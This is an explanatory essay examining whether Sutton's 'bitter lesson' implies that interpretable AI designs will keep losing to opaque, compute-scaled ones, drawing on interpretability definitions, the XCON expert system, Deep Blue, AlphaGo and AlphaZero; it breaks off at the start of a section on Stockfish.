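# Does the Bitter Lesson Predict That Transparent AI Designs Will Keep Losing?

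## Sutton's argument and the prediction drawn from it

The bitter lesson is the claim that, throughout the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning and later shared the 2024 Turing Award, set it out in a short essay in March 2019. Other writers have since drawn on it to predict that AI designs chosen because people can understand them will keep losing to opaque designs that scale better.

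If the prediction is right, a hospital or regulator that insists on a system whose reasons people can follow will have to accept a weaker one, and the most capable systems will be the ones people understand least. Whether the prediction follows from what Sutton wrote is a separate question.

### Basic terms

For decades much AI research was symbolic. People wrote facts and rules in explicit symbols, and a program derived conclusions from them. A medical program might contain a rule that fever and a stiff neck call for a meningitis test, and a doctor who doubted the program's advice could trace which rules had produced it. Hand-built knowledge is any rule, feature or structure that people write into a system.

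A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in it takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$\text{output} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s and *b* are the unit's parameters, and *f* can be as simple as "replace any negative number with zero". The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of parameters.

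Nobody types those parameters in. Engineers start with big blocks of random numbers and adjust them little by little, as the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) explains in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. This is training. At each step a program runs examples through the network, measures the error, works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

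$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \text{step size} \times \frac{\text{change in error}}{\text{change in } w}$$

The training procedure is clear enough that students in a first machine learning course often have to program it themselves. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) uses that fact to distinguish the training, which is transparent, from the trained network, which is not. Anyone who has the file can read every parameter, but reading billions of numbers does not show how they combine to produce an answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that modern AI systems are "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". A system is opaque if its results come from learned numbers that no one can yet translate into reasons, and a design is legible if people build it so that they can follow how it reaches its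 results.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. The two broad ways to turn it into better performance are search and learning. Search means trying many possibilities and keeping the best. A chess program that considers 30 moves at each turn must examine 900 positions to look two turns ahead and 810,000 to look four ahead, so more compute lets it look further ahead. Learning means adjusting a system from data or experience, as in the training just described, and more compute allows a larger network or more examples.

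### What Sutton argued

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. He attributes this to the continuing exponential fall in the cost of computation, a generalization of Moore's law, which describes the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Most researchers, he says, work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case hand-built knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available.

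Sutton doesn't say how fast the price of computation falls, so suppose for illustration that it halves every two years. The same budget then buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. If hand-built knowledge improves a system's performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, a method without that knowledge will match the system in under seven years, provided the system doesn't improve in the meantime. But the system's owners can buy the cheaper computation too, and if both systems gained equally from it, the hand-built one would keep its lead indefinitely.

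So Sutton's conclusion requires both that computation gets cheaper and that hand-built systems benefit less from having more of it. He asserts the second point in one sentence, saying that building in human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less suited to exploiting computation, and he relies on the history to support it.

Sutton condenses that history into four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. Doing so always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, however, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning, the two methods that he says "seem to scale arbitrarily". His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He presents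 them as some of the most prominent examples, not as a sample, and does not look for fields where hand-built knowledge was not overtaken.

Sutton also leaves more room for human knowledge than the essay's reputation suggests. He writes that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. Besides the complication of methods, he gives two reasons: time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and people become psychologically committed to their approach. Both reasons concern researchers, so a laboratory with enough staff, or with a way to add knowledge with little effort, might avoid them.

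Sutton does not discuss transparency, interpretability or explanation. He contrasts what researchers put into a system with what the system finds by computation, and this distinction does not determine whether a person can follow the finished system. A program with fifty thousand interacting hand-written rules could be too complex for anyone to follow, while a five-line checklist fitted to data by a learning algorithm could be easy to understand.

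### How the essay became an argument about transparency

Readers can usually tell from a hand-written rule why its author wrote it, but that reason is lost when engineers replace the rule with learned parameters. The history of hand-built systems losing can therefore look like one of legible systems losing.

Nate Soares (2023) states the step most clearly, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He says early AI researchers wanted a working theory of cognition but failed to develop one, whereas today's engineers train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand minds. He writes that people at the forefront of the field have taken the bitter lesson to heart, and that it suggests the fastest path to more powerful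 systems will probably continue to be "one that doesn't shed much light on how those systems work".

Soares grants that there may be plenty to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally, and his claim concerns only the fastest path to capability. A slower, more legible path to the same capability could exist, and it would lose only if developers were unwilling to wait.

Soares cares about the point because of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without a science of artificial minds. Regulators would struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones, and any theory of how such a system thinks would have to work the first time failure could be catastrophic. He also expects most research on steering AI to make it more capable as well, which weighs against the stronger prediction.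 He suspects that the inside of a trained network is a tangle of hacks and coincidences, and that untangling it would remove waste and error. On that view, understanding a system improves its performance, but the understanding comes after the scaling.

Some readers rejected Soares's picture of a science that had lapsed. In the discussion under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, one compared it to saying that aerodynamics used to be a science until people started building planes. A defender replied that the Wright brothers were much better placed to understand flight than anyone now is to understand language models, and likened machine learning, with its few shallow rules of thumb, to ancient cookery and medicine. The reply seems right about individual systems, since builders can know which recipes work and still be unable to explain how a particular network does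 what it does. Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that understanding may have to wait for capability, because the Wrights solved the problem of control quickly once they had a glider capable enough to work on.

Two years earlier, Jacob Cannell (2021) had drawn a bleaker version of the inference in *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* ("DL" is deep learning, the training of networks with many layers). Cannell described a repeating pattern in vision and language research. Human designers make their systems steadily more complex until a simpler, more general model replaces their work with automated optimization, which cheaper compute has made affordable. People still design the network's overall layout and the training algorithm by hand, but Cannell predicted that machines would take over those tasks too. Cannell listed "Interpretability will fail" among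 the consequences, because the resulting systems would be more of a black box than today's.

Cannell softened this considerably when challenged. A commenter argued that self-optimizing systems might develop specialized parts, as brains do, and so become easier to interpret than current networks. Cannell replied that he was exploring something of a worst case and was not convinced that interpretability is doomed. He thought the disagreement depended on how fast systems grow in complexity, how the resources needed to interpret them grow with it, and how much anyone is willing to commit. The bitter lesson does not determine any of these empirical quantities.

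Advait Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, also starts from Sutton, whom he quotes to explain why models keep growing. He argues that people can absorb only so much explanation before it overwhelms them, which limits how long a useful explanation can be. As a model grows, an explanation of fixed length has to compress more and leave more out. Sarkar concludes that explanation is probably in a race against complexity and may never win it, though he finds this less alarming than it sounds. His argument applies most directly to explanations of single predictions by existing models. For models constrained from the start to work in human terms, he says only that it is not clear the approach is always possible.

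1a3orn accepts much of the same history. Thousands of specialists spent years hand-building systems for vision, translation and speech, and fairly simple neural networks overtook them within a handful of years. 1a3orn infers that substantially easier-to-interpret alternatives probably do not exist, but attributes this to the subject matter. Any model that predicted the whole of human writing as well as GPT-4 did would have to represent a great deal about the world, and would be hard to understand whatever its components. This would explain why legible rivals are scarce without implying that neural networks are especially inscrutable, and 1a3orn is fairly optimistic that researchers can learn to interpret them.

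### The prediction as five premises

Put together from these sources, the argument for the prediction runs as follows.

1. Methods that scale with compute beat hand-built ones.
2. The systems that won were opaque, and the systems that lost were legible.
3. Requiring a system to be legible costs performance, and more compute does not remove the cost.
4. The conditions that produced this record will persist.
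5. Developers choose among designs by their performance.

The history alone does not show that legible systems will keep losing. Even if every losing system was legible, it may have lost because people built it by hand. If so, a legible system that learned from data could do as well as any other. The prediction therefore also needs the claim that legibility itself reduces performance. Someone who could measure that reduction directly, across a wide enough range of compute, would hardly need the history.

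Sutton argues that scalable methods beat hand-built ones, but he doesn't say whether the winning methods were opaque. The claim that they were is an addition to his argument, and it needs checking case by case, because search is one of his two winning methods and a programmer can read a search routine line by line.

The idea that legibility reduces performance is older than Sutton's essay. A year before it, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) warned that an interpretable method may perform worse than a deep neural network, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the worry a "long-standing concern" of interpretability research. The consequences depend on how the performance gap changes with compute. If a legible model needs three times the compute for the same result, then at the halving rate supposed above it trails by a little over three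 years, which a patient or well-funded developer could accept. If it improves more slowly with each increase in compute, it falls further behind as systems grow. If its error levels off at a higher value, no amount of compute will close the gap.

Whether the conditions will persist depends partly on computation, which Sutton expects to keep getting cheaper. Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports exponential growth in computing power since 2012, along with better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) raises an objection about data, arguing that brute computation wins where data are plentiful and their patterns are stable, but that simple methods encoding knowledge of the field do better where conditions shift. Sutton doesn't state this restriction, but his two board games fit it well because their rules are fixed.

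Sutton's essay is about what works, and it also doesn't claim that developers choose by performance. Sarkar adds that premise, predicting that customers "will prefer a cheaper or more performant model over a more explainable one". He supports this with a general appeal to history. His firmer evidence covers low-stakes products. In interviews and diary studies, users of media recommenders and search autocompletion rarely wanted explanations. He accepts that medicine and criminal justice are different, but notes that larger models tend to be more general, so one model may serve both trivial and serious purposes. In that case, the preferences of people who want a quick answer could shape which models are available to hospitals.

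## What it means for a design to be legible

The second premise of the argument is that the winning systems were opaque and the losing ones legible. Researchers use "legible", "interpretable" and "transparent" for several different properties, and a system can have one without the others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term, and he wanted every such claim to start with a definition.

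### Four senses of the word

A design can be legible in four senses, which a satellite navigation program illustrates. Its procedure is legible if people know which algorithm it runs. Many such programs work outward from the starting point and record the quickest route found so far to each junction, a method a student can learn in an afternoon. A chess program's search routine is legible in the same way. The program's parts are legible if people know what each stored quantity stands for, such as the time needed to drive one stretch of road. The program as a whole is legible if a person can predict what it will do, which is easy when the map covers a village with six roads but hopeless when it covers France. Its output is legible if someone can check the answer without knowing how the program reached it. A driver can confirm on a paper map that the route leads to the destination, but it is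 much harder to confirm that no quicker route exists.

Whether anyone can check an output depends mostly on the question. A computer can check a formal proof regardless of what produced it, but nobody can check a five-year survival forecast on the day it is made, whether it comes from a checklist or a neural network. Checkable output therefore does little to distinguish legible designs from opaque ones.

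### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton's own division has three parts and matches these senses only roughly. He calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. This is a strict version of legibility of the whole. People can sometimes predict a system's behaviour without simulating it. For instance, if a credit formula gives income a positive weight, anyone can see that raising income alone will never lower the score, however many other terms the formula has.

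Researchers can measure simulatability by asking people what a model will output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this with multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas. To test what Lipton calls decomposability, it also asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. A model is decomposable, or legible in its parts, if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions, in which one branch point reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

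Lipton's third term, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm, not the finished model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep networks. Later papers kept the term but changed its meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure that produces an output, and gives the example of a program that classifies a new case by copying the class of the most similar stored case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to any model whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A deep network fails Lipton's test but arguably passes the 2026 one, since anyone with the file can read every multiplication,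 though people mostly don't know what algorithm those multiplications carry out.

A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges the three kinds as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person who doesn't know what *a* and *b* measure can still compute 3*a* + 2*b*. The formula is legible as a whole, in the sense that the person can predict its output, even though its parts mean nothing to them.

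Lipton has no term for checkable output. He discusses explanations that people generate after training, such as a sentence of justification or a heat map over an image, but these describe the model and do not verify its answer. They can also be wrong. He mentions a system that learns to explain a game-playing program's moves by imitating human players' explanations, and notes that what it produces may sound plausible without describing what the program did.

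### What size does to rules and formulas

The procedure, the parts and the whole are all legible in an expert system with ten rules, each of which tests a different yes-or-no fact about a patient. There are only 1,024 possible combinations of facts, so a doctor with enough time could list them all and see what the system recommends for each.

Lipton argues that a system's legibility depends on its size, not on whether it uses rules. He writes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a long rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. But size can be a misleading measure of legibility. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about each case can have more than a million end points (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A person can follow any single decision in 20 steps but cannot survey the whole tree. Someone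 appealing one decision could reasonably call the tree legible, while someone who wants to know how the system will behave next year could reasonably disagree.

A linear formula with 10,000 inputs has perhaps the simplest procedure of any model:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10{,}000}x_{10{,}000} + b$$

At ten seconds per term, a person would need about 28 hours to compute one score. The individual weights are also harder to interpret than they look. Each seems to give the strength of the connection between one input and the result, but its value depends on which other inputs the formula contains. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine.

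Linear models have another problem that matters more for the premise. Lipton says they often need inputs that engineers have heavily processed by hand to perform as well as a deep network, and those inputs can be hard to understand. The network can work from raw data whose meaning is obvious, such as a series of blood pressure readings. In that comparison, adding hand-built knowledge makes the parts of the model less legible.

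### XCON, an expert system with thousands of rules

According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), most of the interesting behaviour in the expert systems that companies used came from knowledge that experts had articulated and engineers had stored explicitly. One of the best known was R1, which John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built for Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer that called its version XCON. Customers could choose from many components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON checked and completed each order, then worked out where the parts should go in the cabinets.

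Stephen Polit of DEC writes in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, about 1,000 when the company's own staff could take over its maintenance roughly a year later, and 2,500 by the time of his article. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is some 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC found it harder and harder to change, and developed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it in.

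Each rule had a condition and an action, and the program carried out the action when the facts of the order met the condition. Anyone could learn that procedure, and an engineer who knew the language could read any rule. It was harder to know what a rule was for. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and says that a major difficulty with large rule-based systems is that the role of each rule is usually not well specified, which makes rules hard to understand and modify. Rules also interact, because one rule's action can change the facts that another tests. With 6,200 rules, there are about 19 million pairs that might interact. Most will not, but an engineer who changes a rule has to know which rules interact with it.

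Some of this trouble had little to do with legibility. DEC's products kept changing, and any program that described them would have needed constant revision. Polit adds that most of the first maintainers were not experts in AI, and that none of them knew the language the system was written in. A rule that is clear to the person who wrote it may be hard for a later maintainer to understand.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a later system that configured telephone equipment at AT&T. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. DEC's product knowledge had been too complex for one person to maintain, so the company had divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialize. AT&T instead wrote its product knowledge in a deliberately restricted language with no negation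 and no true "or". These restrictions let the software detect contradictions automatically and let product experts read the descriptions with a little help. Wright and colleagues report no major problems from the restrictions. They were describing their own system, and its products may have been simpler than DEC's, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the form of the rules accounted for some of XCON's trouble, and that the legibility of a large hand-built system depends partly on what its language allows.

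### Whether labels make a model legible

The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further than Lipton in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He argues that systems built on logic or probability look legible mainly because people have given their parts helpful names.

His example is a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely it is that the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and a wet sidewalk is more likely to be slippery. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete situation:

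$$P(\text{season}) \times P(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{season}) \times P(\text{rain} \mid \text{season}) \times P(\text{wet} \mid \text{sprinkler, rain}) \times P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{wet})$$

With four seasons and yes-or-no values for everything else, the model has 17 numbers. It matches how people think about sidewalks and seems easy to understand.

But the program never uses the words that label its nodes. It would compute exactly the same results if "season" and "sprinkler" were replaced with random strings. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. For him, interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. A fair test of a Bayes net would therefore involve removing the labels and trying to work out what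 each node represents, as researchers do with units in a neural network. Even with the labels on, a node called "tree" may fail to track trees reliably. He suggests that people may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because an unlabelled network at least does not give them a false sense of understanding.

The argument is strong against learned models with hidden variables, where nobody chose what the nodes mean, but weaker against models whose variables people measure. If the value for "season" comes from a calendar and the value for "sprinkler" comes from a sensor on the valve, the labels record where the values came from, and deleting them loses that information. Several commenters made versions of this point.

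A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, which means writing statistical models as computer programs, distinguished legible structure from good names. Researchers can restrict a learning system to building models from pieces that people understand. For example, a program that analyses a series of measurements might be limited to combining trends, repeating cycles and sudden changes. Anyone can then inspect the model to see whether the data contain a cycle, even if every variable has a meaningless name. The commenter thought such restrictions might reduce capability in some areas, such as recognizing low-level visual patterns, but not in others, such as learning how the parts of a piece of furniture fit together.

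Another commenter argued that a constrained structure leaves less to inspect. A program that uses a Bayes net reaches its answers by a known method of combining probabilities, whereas a trained network can perform almost any computation that fits in its layers. If researchers discovered that a trained network was doing probabilistic inference on a large Bayes net, they would count it as major progress, and anyone who uses a Bayes net directly starts with that knowledge. Wentworth called this a decent argument and accepted part of it. In the terms used here, the argument shows that a Bayes net's procedure can be legible even when its parts are not, and Wentworth's original argument was mostly about the parts.

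### Whether legible structure survives scaling

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with the main point but thought Wentworth's title too strong. If a probabilistic model needs five parameters for a task and a neural network needs five thousand, the network is obviously harder to interpret. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can understand neither, and it hardly matters that one is a thousand times smaller. Today's probabilistic models have a handful of meaningful parameters, but Byrnes expects that versions scaled up to human-level intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes that an algorithm inferred from data.

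He was willing to believe that people can follow the structure of a small program for recognizing handwritten characters. But he doubted that the structure would stay legible in a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated, and he did not see how anyone could automatically put English names on a leading mathematician's intuitions. Hand-coding would not avoid the difficulty. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, says that source code containing everyday facts, such as the usual colour of tires, would become so long that it would be "basically inscrutable".

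Even the advantage of having fewer parameters may not hold. According to one reply to Byrnes, flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as deep networks. They can be much smaller only where people understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in a physics experiment, or where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all the available information.

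Byrnes's doubt is a forecast, because nobody in the exchange could point to a probabilistic model of the size he had in mind. One commenter offered large hand-written programs as counterevidence, including a game engine and an epidemic simulator, which teams can repair and extend even though no single person fully understands them. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth argued that large hand-written programs are hard to interpret too, because their variables stop matching what their names suggest, and that many common bugs are of this kind. XCON lends some support to both views, since it still performed satisfactorily at 6,200 rules but DEC found it increasingly hard to change.

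The table applies three of the senses to the designs discussed so far. It omits checkable output because that depends on the task.

| Design | Procedure | Parts | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system with ten rules | Legible | Legible | Legible |
| XCON with 6,200 rules | Legible | Rules readable, but their purpose often unclear | Not legible |
| Linear formula with 10,000 inputs | Legible | Legible if the inputs have clear meanings, though weights can mislead | Too long to simulate, though some general behaviour is predictable |
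| Bayes net with a billion nodes, learned from data | Legible | Mostly not, unless someone works out what the nodes represent | Not legible |
| Neural network with billions of parameters | Arithmetic known, learned algorithm mostly unknown | Mostly not legible | Not legible |

### Hand-built, small and legible

Early AI systems tended to be hand-built, small and legible. People wrote them rule by rule, which kept them small, and a reader could follow them largely because they were small. But a system can have some of these properties without the others. XCON was hand-built but grew too large for anyone to predict its behavior. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests decision trees that are small and legible even though an algorithm learns them from data. It limits their depth to keep them simple enough for a person to simulate.

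The second premise is therefore most plausible for procedures and parts. Hand-built systems usually ran a known algorithm on quantities that someone had named, and we don't understand large neural networks in the same way. The premise is much weaker for whole systems, because a hand-built system large enough to compete on a hard task might also have been impossible for anyone to predict.

Size may also explain why the losing systems lost, in addition to the hand-building that Sutton blames. A small hand-built program that was replaced by a large learned network may have been too small for the task. A historical case counts against legibility itself only if it shows that the part people could understand held the system back.

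## Chess and Go: which part of the winning programs was opaque

A chess program has two main parts. The search works through positions that could arise from the current one, and the evaluation scores the positions where the search stops. By 1997, programs that relied on deep search had overtaken programs that tried to imitate human judgement. Around 2020, learned evaluations overtook evaluations written by people. Learning made the programs opaque, but Sutton concentrates on the 1997 victory and mentions learning in chess only in passing.

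### How a chess program searches

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program tries all nine combinations, and the evaluation scores the resulting positions. Higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
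| C | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. White can therefore count on 3 points after move A, but only 2 after B and 1 after C, and should play A. Programmers call this rule minimax. In a deeper tree the program starts from the bottom and applies the same rule at every level:

$$V(\text{position}) = \begin{cases} \text{evaluation} & \text{at the depth limit} \\ \text{highest } V \text{ among the next positions} & \text{if White is to move} \\ \text{lowest } V \text{ among the next positions} & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

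Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. After the program evaluates the replies to move A, White is sure of 3 points. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores 6, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores 1 and rules C out. The program has evaluated six positions instead of nine, and would have needed only five if it had tried the reply worth 1 first. Because the saving depends on the order of the moves, chess programs try the most promising ones first, such as capturing a valuable piece with a less valuable one.

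A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. To look *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), minimax has to evaluate 35^*d* positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta needs

$$35^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + 35^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down.

| Half-moves ahead | Minimax | Alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
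| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | about 3 million |

At best, then, alpha-beta searches about twice as deep with the same amount of computation. A person can follow every step of the procedure. It also provides something like a reason for each move it rejects, namely a reply that makes the move no better than one already available, and a person can play out that reply on a board. These reasons extend only to the depth limit, where the program relies entirely on its evaluation of the position.

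### Deep Blue combined search with expert knowledge

IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Sutton attributes the victory to "massive, deep search" and says it dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to exploit human understanding of the game.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine that searched with 480 purpose-built chess chips. It examined about 100 million positions a second when play was full of forcing moves and close to 200 million in quieter positions, and it averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the 1997 match. Schaeffer, in a survey of game-playing programs, puts the human rate at two a second. In three minutes Deep Blue could look at every line of play to a depth of about 12 half-moves, and it followed forcing lines much further. To search 12 half-moves, minimax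 would need to examine more than three billion billion positions, and alpha-beta at its best would need 3.7 billion. At its average match speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes.

The evaluation, however, was full of human knowledge. The chips recognized roughly 8,000 patterns, and the evaluation was essentially the sum of their values. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, but others were intricate. For example, the value of a rook depended on whether pawns stood in its column, whether enemy pieces guarded the far end, how central the column was and where the kings had castled. If the pawn in the rook's way could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value it would have had in an open column. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

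After the 1996 defeat, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation. It raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to fix faults seen against Kasparov and in practice games with grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin and other grandmasters prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions by hand. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, calls speed "secondary", though still important. But the team also more than doubled the number of chips between the matches, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

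Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about neural networks, therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, which seems fairer than Sutton's description. Search did overtake attempts to choose moves the way people do, but Deep Blue still relied on people to define a good position.

People could follow Deep Blue's procedure and name its parts. Campbell and colleagues print the core of its selective search in 37 lines, although one of those lines stands for a large set of rules about which moves are forcing. The whole machine was harder to predict. Its processors divided the work differently depending on small variations in timing, so the search could run differently each time, which made faults harder to track down. The team also found it hard to set the relative values of 8,000 features. When it used a learning method to check some of the values for pawns sheltering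 the king, it found that the hand-set values were systematically too low.

Deep Blue won the 1997 match with a search method that anyone can learn and an evaluation function whose features had names, so the match does not support the claim that the winning systems were opaque.

### Why Go needed a learned evaluation

The same approach failed in Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributes the game's difficulty to its enormous search space and to how hard it is to evaluate positions and moves. The first player has 361 choices, and the first four moves, two by each player, can be played in almost 17 billion ways, compared with about 1.5 million for four moves from a typical chess position.

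Faster computers can search more of the game tree, but they don't provide a way to evaluate positions. A chess player can get a rough idea of who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a group may be safe or doomed depending on stones on the other side of the board. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reports that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge.

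AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, combined a tree search with two kinds of neural network, one to select moves and the other to evaluate positions. It learned first from records of human games. According to an online summary of Silver and colleagues' paper, AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui by five games to none and won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, and a distributed version ran across many machines with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go before, and Silver and colleagues note that people had expected this to take at least another decade. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

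Go thus supports the prediction better than Deep Blue does. People had spent decades trying to write a legible evaluation for Go, and the results were too weak to guide a search to professional level. Nobody found a better set of rules, though further work might have produced one.

### AlphaZero applied the method to chess

DeepMind next stopped using human games, then removed the adjustments specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind still supplied the rules of each game and a network layout that matched the board's grid.

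AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both as it follows one line of play after another from the current position. It favours moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high probability from the network and that have led to good positions so far. After many such lines, it recommends the moves it has visited most often.

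When a game ends, training compares the network's outputs with what happened. If *z* is the actual result and **π** is the set of move probabilities that the search arrived at, the procedure adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

$$\text{loss} = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the network predicts the result wrongly, the second grows when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third penalizes large parameters. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets to learn from. More computation improves both, which fits Sutton's argument.

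Training AlphaZero for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors (TPUs) to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. Generating the games alone took 45,000 processor-hours, or about five years on one processor. Scientific American quotes Daylen Yang, a contributor to the chess program Stockfish, who said AlphaZero could learn the knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs". Nielsen guesses, without claiming any evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, which is plausible given how much computation it needed.

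AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, an open-source program with an alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation. In the first 100 games AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* reports a longer match under conditions closer to those of a tournament, in which it won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. Chess programmers usually express such results as a difference in Elo rating, *D*, which corresponds to an average score per game (a draw counts as half) of

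$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

AlphaZero scored 57.45% against Stockfish, so its lead was about 52 Elo points. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

AlphaZero's victory doesn't show how much its evaluation contributed, because its search and hardware were also different from its opponent's. Silver and colleagues suspected that the search mattered. A neural network sometimes makes large errors about particular positions. Alpha-beta can pass the worst of these errors to the top of the tree, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so errors tend to cancel. They also noted that earlier alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluations.

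### Stockfish replaced its evaluation and kept its search

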